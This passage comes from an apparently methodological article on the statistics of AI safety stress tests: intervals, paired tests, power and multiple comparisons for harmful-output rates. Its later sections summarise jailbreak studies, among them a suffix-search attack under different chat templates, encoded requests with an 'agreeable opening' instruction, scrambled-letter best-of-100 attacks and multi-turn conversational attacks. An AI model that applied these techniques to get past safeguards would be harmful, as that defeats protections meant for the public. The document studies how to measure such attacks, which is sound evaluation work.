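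These intervals are wide for the numbers of requests safety researchers commonly use. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks on 150 requests, for which the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks with measured success rates of 45% and 55% on 150 requests could easily be equally effective.

The choice of interval matters more in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, while Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior (every rate equally likely before the test) also did well. For 32 harmful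 answers out of 400, it gives 5.7% to 11.1%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for thousands of questions, but they object to Miller that evaluators can't easily tell when a test is large enough. For a harmful-output rate, the number of harmful answers is a better guide to this than the number of requests. In the table, the methods give similar intervals at 32 harmful answers but very different ones at 2.

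### Comparing the same requests under both conditions

The Wilson intervals for the two conditions overlap slightly, since one ends at 11.1% and the other begins at 10.1%. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, because the standard error of a difference between independent rates is smaller than the sum of their separate standard errors. The intervals also don't account for the use of the same requests in both conditions, which makes the comparison more precise still. The following table groups the requests by their results in both conditions.

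| | Harmful under stress | Harmless under stress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Harmless at baseline | 30 | 338 | 368 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The 22 requests with two harmful answers and the 338 with none give no evidence of a change in either direction. The other 40 requests, called discordant pairs, are those whose result changed. If the stress had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the split should be about 20 to 20, but it is 30 to 10.

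McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be. With $b$ for the requests that were harmful only at baseline and $c$ for those harmful only under stress, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{40} = 10.$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.002. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the stress had no effect. The 95% interval for the rise is

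$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n} = 5.0 \pm 3.1 \text{ points},$$

or about 1.9 to 8.1 points. The 360 unchanged requests don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the rise. The same 40 discordant pairs among 4,000 requests would have given the same p-value and a rise of only half a point.

An evaluator who treated the two runs as independent would get a p-value of about 0.02 and an interval of 0.8 to 9.2 points. The reason is that some requests are much easier than others to get a harmful answer to, with or without stress. If the results were unrelated, about 4 requests would have been harmful in both conditions by chance, and the actual number was 22. In general,

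$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_{\text{stress}} - \hat{p}_{\text{base}}) = \text{Var}(\hat{p}_{\text{stress}}) + \text{Var}(\hat{p}_{\text{base}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat{p}_{\text{stress}}, \hat{p}_{\text{base}}).$$

When a set happens to contain many easy requests, both rates go up and the difference hardly changes. The independent analysis leaves out the covariance term, which accounts for this. Here the results have a correlation of 0.49, which cuts the variance of the difference almost in half. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because the evaluator has already collected the data.

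Recent safety studies use McNemar's paired test fairly often. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tests a method for protecting AI agents from attack, ran 70 attack tasks with and without the defense in each of 15 settings. The test showed a significant reduction in 13 of them. The paper also pools all 1,050 pairs, of which 385 improved and 11 got worse, giving a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-78}$. This p-value assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful in a grid covering several models, but the split is so uneven that the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption.

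When the model picks its words partly at random, some results change between any two runs, so the 30 newly harmful requests can't all be attributed to the stress. Repeating the baseline would also produce discordant pairs, split about evenly between the two directions. Only an imbalance between the directions is evidence of an effect. Identifying which requests became more vulnerable requires several answers to each.

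### Which version of McNemar's test to use

The p-value above uses the normal approximation. The exact test calculates the probability of 30 or more heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin and doubles it to cover both directions, which gives 0.0022. A third version, the mid-p test, subtracts the probability of exactly 30 heads from the exact p-value, which gives 0.0015.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the rate should be at most 5%. The exact test's rate stayed below 4% and averaged 2%, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. The normal version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% and detected real differences almost as well as the normal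 version. In a medical study of 21 children, where a lung problem became more common after a transplant, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against using the exact test in any situation, and Arawjo's simulations of small AI evaluations also favor mid-p.

Many AI papers, including *EvoSafeHarness*, still use the exact version of McNemar's test. Their significant results would also be significant under the mid-p version, and some of their insignificant ones might be too. The choice matters most when few results change. With five discordant pairs, all changing in the same direction, the exact p-value is 0.06 and the mid-p value is 0.03.

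Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for pairing, but Arawjo found that a simpler method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case accuracy. The Bonett and Price method adds one to each of $b$ and $c$ and two to $n$, then applies nearly the same formula as above. In the running example it also gives 1.9 to 8.1 points, so the disagreement matters mainly for smaller tests.

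### Ten answers to each request

If the evaluator samples ten answers to each of the 400 requests, the 4,000 answers are not independent, because a model that gives a harmful answer to a request once is much more likely to do so again. A second answer to the same request therefore provides less new information than an answer to a new request.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two answers to the same request, and $m$ the number of answers per request. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance, compared with the same number of independent answers:

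$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the design effect is 6.4, so the 4,000 answers give the same precision as $4{,}000/6.4 = 625$ independent ones. A correlation of 0.6 is high but not implausible. At a baseline rate of 8%, it means that when one answer to a request is harmful, another answer to the same request is harmful 63% of the time.

The standard error of the baseline rate is then 1.09 points. Applying the binomial formula to all 4,000 answers would wrongly give 0.43 points. With one answer per request, the standard error would be 1.36 points, so collecting ten times as many answers reduces it by only a fifth. Even unlimited answers per request would leave it at 1.05 points, because the 400 requests are themselves a sample.

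For a difference between two conditions, repeated answers help much more. With $K$ answers per request in each condition, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

$\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect of the stress varies between requests, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness of single answers in the two conditions. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between requests, so most of the variance of the difference is sampling noise, about 77% in the running example if $\rho$ is 0.6 in both conditions. In that case, ten answers per request would cut the standard error of the rise from 1.6 points to 0.9.

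To get the right standard error without estimating $\rho$, the evaluator can calculate the share of harmful answers for each request in each condition, subtract one share from the other, and treat the 400 differences as the data. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of whether AI agents act on information that users have withdrawn, used a similar method. It ran two memory systems ten times in each of 81 situations, then compared them by situation instead of treating the 810 runs as separate.

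Requests can also come in related groups, like the 24 bomb-making requests in AdvBench or several translations of one request. Miller handles these with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is unreliable when there are few groups and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better. If the language model responds the same way to all requests from a template, 400 requests written from 20 templates provide closer to 20 independent observations than 400.

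### These requests or requests like them

Whether the choice of requests should count as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all questions of the same kind. Similarly, when a harmful-output rate describes only these 400 requests, the only uncertainty comes from random sampling of the answers. Extending the claim to similar requests adds uncertainty from the selection of the 400.

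If the measured rise in the running example were still 5 points with ten answers, the 95% intervals for the rise, under the same assumption about $\rho$, would be as follows.

| Answers per request in each condition | Rise on these 400 requests | Rise on requests like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 7.7 points | 1.9 to 8.1 points |
| 10 | 4.2 to 5.8 points | 3.3 to 6.7 points |

A single answer per request isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variation, so the figure of 2.3 to 7.7 depends entirely on the assumed correlation.

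NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, states that its p-values apply only to its own 45 pairs of scenarios. That is defensible because the scenarios were built by hand, not sampled from a population. But people who read about a stress test usually want to know about requests they might see in future, so they need the wider interval. Even that interval covers only requests from the same population, so it doesn't account for the difference between AdvBench and what criminals actually type.

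### Noise draws and fine-tuning seeds

Some stresses are random. Adding noise to a model's activations uses random numbers, and fine-tuning depends on a seed that fixes, among other things, the order of the training examples. If the evaluator uses one pattern of noise for all 400 requests, any peculiarity of that pattern affects every result. More requests would then make the estimate of that pattern's effect more precise, but would give no information about the effect of another pattern. Drawing fresh noise for each request largely avoids this problem. This is not possible with fine-tuning, because each fine-tuned model is produced with a single seed.

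Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the model with five seeds and measures rises of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 percentage points on the same requests, for a mean of 5. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent would give an interval of roughly 3.6 to 6.4 points. Treating the five rises as the data gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and with so few seeds the multiplier is 2.8 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 0.4 to 9.6. The wider interval is the right one for a claim that fine-tuning of this kind raises the rate on these requests. Extending the claim to other requests requires a method that accounts for variation across both seeds and requests.

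A mixed-effects logistic model does this. Let $x$ be 0 at baseline and 1 under stress, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of a harmful answer to request $i$ with seed or noise draw $j$. One version of the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i + w_j)\,x.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value while $p_{ij}$ stays between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the stress. The term $u_i$ is how readily the model answers request $i$, $v_i$ is how much more or less than average the stress affects that request, and $w_j$ is the effect of seed $j$. The software estimates how widely $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_j$ vary. The equation has no separate term for random sampling because answers with the same $p_{ij}$ already differ by chance.

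Leaving out $v_i$ is a common shortcut. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, fits models in which each prompt has its own starting level but not its own response to the conditions. This assumes a condition shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. If a stress affects some prompts much more than others, the interval for $\beta_1$ will be too narrow.

The effect is also estimated as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. In the running example, the odds of a harmful answer rise by an estimated factor of $c/b = 3$ for an individual request, but by a factor of only 1.7 overall, because averaging over easy and hard requests dilutes the effect. Both figures are correct and describe the same rise of 5 percentage points. Converting the estimate back to percentage points avoids the confusion.

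Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed models fitted the data, they gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian versions in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and say these remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Mixed models usually assume that request difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale. Safety data may not fit this assumption, because many requests may have almost no chance of a harmful answer while a few nearly always get one. A sensible check is to compare the number of requests that the mixed model predicts will get no harmful answers with the actual number.

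The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The evaluator draws 400 requests at random with replacement from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every answer to each drawn request under both conditions. The evaluator recalculates the rise and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual answers would be a mistake because it would break the link between answers to the same request.

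Bowyer and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, as does Arawjo. In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The bootstrap is probably adequate for 400 requests, but resampling only five seeds would be close to useless. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found a related weakness on a benchmark for AI agents. As the amount of data changed, estimates from a bootstrap over groups moved four times as much as those from a Bayesian mixed model.

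### How many requests a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant effect when there is one. Researchers often aim for 80%. For McNemar's test, with $\psi$ for the expected share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ for the rise to detect, the required number of requests is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

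The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $\psi = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5$ points, as in the running example, $n$ is about 312. The 400 requests give a power of about 89%. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points with the same share of discordant pairs would take about 1,250 requests, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

Miller's more general formula gives nearly the same result for single answers and also covers repeated answers. The figures below are for a 5-point rise, again with $\rho = 0.6$.

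| Design | Requests per condition | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests in each condition, 1 answer each | 589 | 589 |
| Same requests, 1 answer each | 312 | 312 |
| Same requests, 2 answers each | about 190 | about 380 |
| Same requests, 10 answers each | about 95 | about 950 |

New requests are therefore a better use of computing time than repeated answers, but repeated answers can make up for a shortage of good requests. With JailbreakBench's 100 requests, one answer to each and 10% discordant pairs, a test could reliably detect only a rise of roughly 9 points or more.

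An evaluator has to guess $\psi$ in advance, and a small pilot run helps. The guess matters a great deal on sets where the baseline is near zero and few results change. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, the two memory systems gave different results in only 17 of the 81 situations, split 10 to 7. The paper notes that a significant result would have required a split of at least 13 to 4, so its test could only have found a large difference.

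Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. If the true rise is 2 points but an estimate must be at least 5 points to reach significance, every estimate published as significant will overstate the rise by at least 3 points.

### Many layers and many doses

An evaluator might add noise at eight of the layers in a model's computation, at five strengths each, which makes 40 conditions to compare with the baseline. At a significance level of 0.05, 40 tests would yield about two false alarms if the noise never changed the rate. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

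The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 40 tests the threshold is 0.00125, so the running example's p-value of 0.0016 would be slightly too high. The result is much less convincing as the best of 40 comparisons than it would be as the only planned one. The correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary when the aim is to find promising layers for further study.

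The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k \times 0.05/40$. The tests with the $k$ smallest p-values count as significant. A p-value of 0.0016 would be significant if at least one other test had a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

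Papers differ in whether they correct for multiple tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. *SudoBench* reports 270 McNemar tests with no correction and describes each as a separate diagnostic. If none of its conditions had any effect, up to about 14 of these tests could be significant by chance, so its isolated significant results need cautious interpretation.

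Forty comparisons with one baseline run are also not independent. If the baseline run happens to produce few harmful answers, every stress condition will seem to raise the rate. Dunnett's test is designed to compare several conditions with one shared reference. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) combines it with a mixed-effects logistic model to compare several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. The test corrects the significance level, but sampling more answers at baseline than in each stress condition also helps, because every comparison uses the baseline answers.

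Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no separate correction, because it estimates all the effects together and pulls extreme ones toward the average. This is reasonable if the layers are broadly alike. If one layer really differs from the other seven, the model may shrink its effect too much.

Evaluators tend to focus on the worst of the 40 results. Even if the stress has no effect, the largest of 40 independent measured changes will average about 3.5 points when each has a standard error of 1.6 points. Evaluators should therefore measure the worst condition again with new answers, and preferably new requests, before reporting the size of the change.

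A trend test uses the order of the doses and replaces several comparisons with one. Suppose that the counts of harmful answers at noise strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 32, 38, 45 and 52 out of 400. No difference between adjacent strengths is close to significant. The Cochran–Armitage test for a steady rise across all four gives a p-value of about 0.014, even though it ignores the pairing. In the mixed model, the evaluator can use the dose as $x$, which makes $\beta_1$ the slope.

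A slope is a poor summary if the rate rises and then falls, which can happen when strong stress makes the answers incoherent. A test for a straight-line trend could then miss a large effect at medium doses. Plotting the rate at each dose, or adding a curvature term to the model, helps detect such an effect.

### Graded scores

Some judges give a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Converting these scores to yes-or-no labels loses information, since a rise from 2 to 3 might disappear or count as a full change, depending on the cutoff. Averaging the scores avoids the cutoff, but the average is hard to interpret because the difference in harm between 1 and 2 may not equal that between 4 and 5.

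Machado and colleagues ran different versions of AdvBench's 520 requests on seven open models, with and without a safety instruction or an attack, and compared the scores with the Mann–Whitney test. This test uses the order of the scores and does not assume they are equally spaced. However, it is meant for two independent groups, and the prompt versions were compared on the same requests. When results on the same requests are positively correlated, ignoring the pairing usually makes real differences harder to detect.

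The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the usual paired alternative. It ranks the changes in score by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases, so a change of two steps counts for more than a change of one. The Friedman test is for three or more conditions. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) used it in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* to compare attack success across six categories of harm, then compared pairs of categories using Wilcoxon tests with a Bonferroni correction.

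A cumulative logit model also estimates how large the change is. For each cutoff $s$ between 1 and 4, it sets

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{score} > s)}{\Pr(\text{score} \le s)} = \theta_s + \beta x,$$

and a term for each request can account for pairing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a model of this type to analyze how many steps of a laboratory procedure people completed with and without AI help. The single $\beta$ means that the condition multiplies the odds of passing every cutoff by the same factor. A stress that turned refusals into vague partial answers, but produced no more fully harmful ones, would violate this assumption. Reporting the share of answers at each score would show it immediately.

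### Claims that a stress had no effect

Evaluators often want to show that a change is harmless, for example that a compressed model refuses as reliably as the original. A non-significant result doesn't show this. Suppose the original model gives 32 harmful answers and the compressed model gives 34, with 13 requests getting a harmful answer only after compression and 11 only before. The p-value is 0.68, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.9, which would be more than a third of the baseline rate.

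An equivalence test assumes that the rate changed by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then tests whether the true change is above the lower margin and below the upper one, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins. Here that interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5 points, so the result supports equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. With 6% discordant pairs and no true change, the evaluator would need about 1,285 requests for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. Showing that a stress is harmless can therefore take far more data than showing that it is harmful.

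Choosing the margin requires a judgment about safety and can't be done by formula alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways of combining human and AI decisions, treats differences within 1 percentage point as practically equivalent. A margin of 2 points might be acceptable for a model with a baseline of 8%. For a model with a baseline of 0.1%, it would allow the rate to increase about 20-fold, so a limit on the ratio of the two rates would make more sense.

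Luettgau and colleagues suggest that fully overlapping Bayesian intervals support a conclusion of equivalence. A fixed margin is safer, since the intervals from two very small tests can overlap completely just because they are wide.

### Significance, size and validity

A p-value of 0.002 is calculated on the assumption that the stress had no effect, so it should not be read as a 0.2% chance that this assumption is true. The probability of an effect also depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on how many other comparisons the evaluator tried.

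A small p-value also does not mean a large effect. With 100,000 requests and the same share of discordant pairs, a rise of 0.3 percentage points would be about as significant as a rise of 5 points is with 400 requests. The confidence interval is more useful for judging the size of the effect. In the running example, the interval makes a fall in the rate implausible, but the rise could be 2 points or 8, and a developer might well respond differently to those.

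All these intervals also assume that the labels are correct and that only the stress changed between the runs. If the judge's false positive rate rose under stress, as in the earlier example, but the true rate stayed at 6.8%, a test with ten times as many requests would give an interval of roughly 4.6 to 6.6 points even though the true change is zero.

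## Stress on the input: wording, templates and conversation length

When the stress is on the input, the assumption that only the stress changed between the two runs can easily be wrong. People phrase the same request in many ways, and the software that passes it to the model adds its own text. An evaluator can vary both the wording and the added text, on purpose or by accident.

### What the model receives

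Before a chat model receives a user's message, software combines it with other text into a single string of tokens. The string often begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that chatbot users rarely see. The user's message comes next, followed by a marker that opens the model's answer. The chat template is the markup that separates these parts. Developers train each model on a particular template, and small departures from it can change the probabilities of the next tokens.

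An evaluator can keep what is being requested the same while changing the request's wording, spelling or language, the system prompt, the template, or the number of conversation turns before the request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls all of these.

Some of these changes happen in ordinary use, and averaging over a random sample of them gives the average harmful-output rate under such changes. An optimized attack instead searches for the most damaging input, for example by adjusting added text step by step or by having another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. Typing errors can also be used in such a search. Machado and colleagues made 100 versions of each request by randomly scrambling its letters and capitalization, then kept the answer that their judge rated most harmful. This gives a best-of-100 rate, whereas one scrambled version per request would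 have tested the effect of bad typing.

A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. The HarmBench researchers hardened a model called R2D2 against Zou and colleagues' attack, which searches for text to add to a request. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 was also fairly resistant to other attacks that try to elicit the same opening words, but remained vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the request.

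### Templates and other settings

Beyer and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.1 8B in six setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any text tried during the search worked.

| Template | Tokens the attack may use | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict filter | 16-bit | 77% |
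| Default in Hugging Face's software | Strict filter | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template | Filter from nanoGCG, a popular attack program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended template | Non-ASCII characters also allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict filter | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict filter | 16-bit | 47% |

The token filter is meant to exclude text that a user couldn't send in a chat, such as the template's own markers. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used programs often let some of this text through, so a few of the attacks counted as successful would be impossible in practice.

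With a system message, the rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The setups with the lowest and highest rates differed in both template and number format. Changing only the template moved the rate by 8 points, and changing only the number format moved it by 6. Differences of this size could be partly due to chance. In a test with 100 requests, for example, a rate of 77% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 84%.

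Removing the system message lowered the rate by 30 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A system message does not necessarily protect the model, since it may contain no safety instructions, and it also changes the text that the attack has to work with.

On Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single space token cut the attack's success rate by 28%. Software often strips such spaces when it converts tokens back into text, so an evaluator who read the answers would see nothing wrong.

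An unrecorded setting can therefore affect the result more than the stress under study. In the running example, the rate rose by 5 points. If the evaluator had run the baseline in one program and the stress condition in another, a template effect of 8 points could have produced the whole rise, or hidden a larger one. Plain requests may be less sensitive to the template than this attack was, but an evaluator would have to check. The simplest precaution is to use the same software for both conditions and save the exact tokens sent to the model.

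For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt, and reproduced two of the developer's published benchmark scores to rule out configuration errors. This is a good check, but it could miss an error that affects refusals without changing math and science scores.

### A study of prompt changes

Machado and colleagues at IBM Research studied how the prompt itself affects seven open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, two versions of Zephyr and two of Mistral. They varied whether each of AdvBench's 520 requests came with a safety prompt, an instruction to begin the answer agreeably, and an attack. A judge model scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as successes.

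The table below gives success rates for an attack that encodes the request as a string of letters and digits. The opening instruction was present throughout.

| Model | Encoded, with safety prompt | Encoded, no safety prompt | Plain text, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22% to 24% | 31% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 7% | under 1% |
| Zephyr, preference-trained | 12% | 10% | 20% |
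| Zephyr, supervised only | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 8% | no data | 57% |
| Mistral, preference-trained | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Mistral, supervised only | 85% | 84% | 23% |

The paper misprints the plain-text figures for Llama 2, Vicuna and the preference-trained Mistral as 0.09, 0.57 and 0.14 in a column of percentages. With 520 requests, the smallest possible nonzero rate is 0.19%, so 0.09% and 0.14% are impossible. The paper's p-values fit 9%, 57% and 14%.

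On this reading, encoding the request lowered the rate for three of the seven models. Small models probably can't decode the text reliably, so they don't understand some requests they would otherwise have answered. An evaluator who tested Vicuna only with encoded requests would have measured 8% and missed the 57% rate for unencoded requests.

The opening instruction had the largest effect. Without it, the encoded attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on every model, including the Zephyr model, where it succeeded 96% of the time with the instruction. Part of this effect might come from the judge, which could count an agreeable opening as a harmful answer even if nothing useful follows. Three volunteers agreed closely with the judge (a kappa of 0.885), but they rated only 52 answers, all from one Mistral model.

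A judge checked on one kind of prompt can be inaccurate on another. Downey-Webb and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels for four kinds of attack on four older models. The labels matched between 20% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack and model. Every agreement rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each was calculated from very few answers.

The safety prompt helped some models, but its effect also depended on the attack. On the preference-trained Mistral, it cut the success rate of the encoded attack from 17% to 8%. When the attack added a string of odd tokens to the request, the success rate rose from 8% without the safety prompt to 15% with it. The effects of separate input changes therefore don't simply add up, so an evaluator who cares about a particular combination has to test it.

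Machado and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the pairing of the scores. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test would have suited the design better. The choice hardly matters for a fall from 96% to zero, but a paired test might have detected a small change where the results were not significant, such as the safety prompt's effect on the supervised Mistral (p = 0.39). The many near-duplicates in AdvBench, however, make p-values too small, which weakens the case for the safety prompt's effect on Llama 2 (p = 0.01).

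The results for Llama 2 also show how noisy the measurements are. The same setup appears in three of the paper's tables, with rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2%. Random sampling could easily produce that spread, so a real effect of 2 points would be hard to detect in this study.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a more natural kind of rewording. The center, based at West Point, tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on three versions of each prompt. One stated a wish to cause harm, another gave no harmful purpose, and the third claimed that the user was a researcher. The center used no jailbreaks and collected only one answer per prompt, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. This design isolates the stated purpose, whereas Golchin and Wetter's revised requests changed more than the alarming words. A higher rate for the researcher version isn't necessarily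 a failure, however, because some policies allow a model to tell a researcher things that it shouldn't tell a self-declared attacker.

### Single messages and conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by Cisco researchers, reports attack success rates for eight open-weight models. The researchers tested each model with 1,024 single prompts. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to hold conversations with the models, each directed at one of 96 malicious aims and adapted to the replies. The conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. The mean success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations.

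The table's last column, which is not from Cisco, gives the highest rates that 5 and 10 independent attempts could produce at each model's single-prompt rate $r$, calculated as $1-(1-r)^K$ for $K$ attempts.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Ceiling for 5 and 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 71% and 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 60% and 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 49% and 74% |
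| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 63% and 86% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 28% and 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 32% and 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 28% and 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 56% and 81% |

Chang and colleagues describe the increase as 2-fold to 10-fold, but the figures in their table range from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. They attribute the increase to models' inability to keep up their defenses over a long exchange. That may well be part of the explanation, but an eight-turn conversation also gives the model eight chances to produce something harmful, compared with one for a single prompt.

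Repeated attempts alone could account for the conversation rates of DeepSeek, GLM and gpt-oss. In practice they would probably account for less, because the ceiling for ten attempts assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. The conversation rates of Qwen3, Phi-4, Llama and Mistral are above that ceiling, though Mistral's is above it by only about a point. Qwen3's is above it by 12 points, so something other than repetition must have contributed.

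The difference between the two conditions may not be due to the conversation itself, because the requests also differed. Chang and colleagues drew the single prompts at random from a private database and wrote the 96 aims for the conversations separately. Many of the single prompts also contained jailbreaks, so neither condition is an unstressed baseline.

The judging is another problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo was both attacker and judge in the conversations it scored. The paper names no judge for the single prompts and reports no human check of either condition, although it warns that its results may include false positives. If the judge assessed each reply, longer conversations would also have given it more chances to flag a harmless reply.

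The number of conversations is also unclear. The paper reports 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 aims with five strategies each would make 480, so 499 is probably the number per model. If 499 were the total, each strategy would have only about a dozen conversations on each model, too few to produce a rate such as the reported 94.78%.

Cisco sells AI security products. The researchers used one of them to run the tests, and the paper recommends buying this kind of protection. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The paper attributes Gemma's small increase to Google's greater emphasis on safety. Another explanation is that Gemma 3 1B, by far the smallest of the eight models, may lose track of a long conversation.

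A fairer test would use the same requests and the same judge in both conditions, and would compare an eight-turn conversation with eight separate attempts at the single prompt. A third condition, with several harmless turns before the plain request, would show whether length alone weakens refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models in conversation give usable information beyond what a web search would find. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) used a series of prompts to ask for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. The study covered 14 models and 20,000 evaluations, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). AISI reports that the models gave little practical help with complex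 crimes, but gave more when a request was broken into harmless-looking queries. A conversation can therefore raise compliance a good deal without making the model very useful to a criminal.

### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI's tests mostly use single requests with and without a known jailbreak. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The American group included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so open weights alone don't explain the gap.

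The 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused during CAISI's ten tasks on developing working exploits for software flaws, which allowed up to 300 messages each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also never refused the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

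CAISI's explanation is that the safeguards depend on overtly malicious framing. This is plausible and fits Golchin and Wetter's results, but the exploit tasks also differ from the 30 requests in content and length. Giving the model the same task with and without a stated criminal purpose would test the explanation directly.
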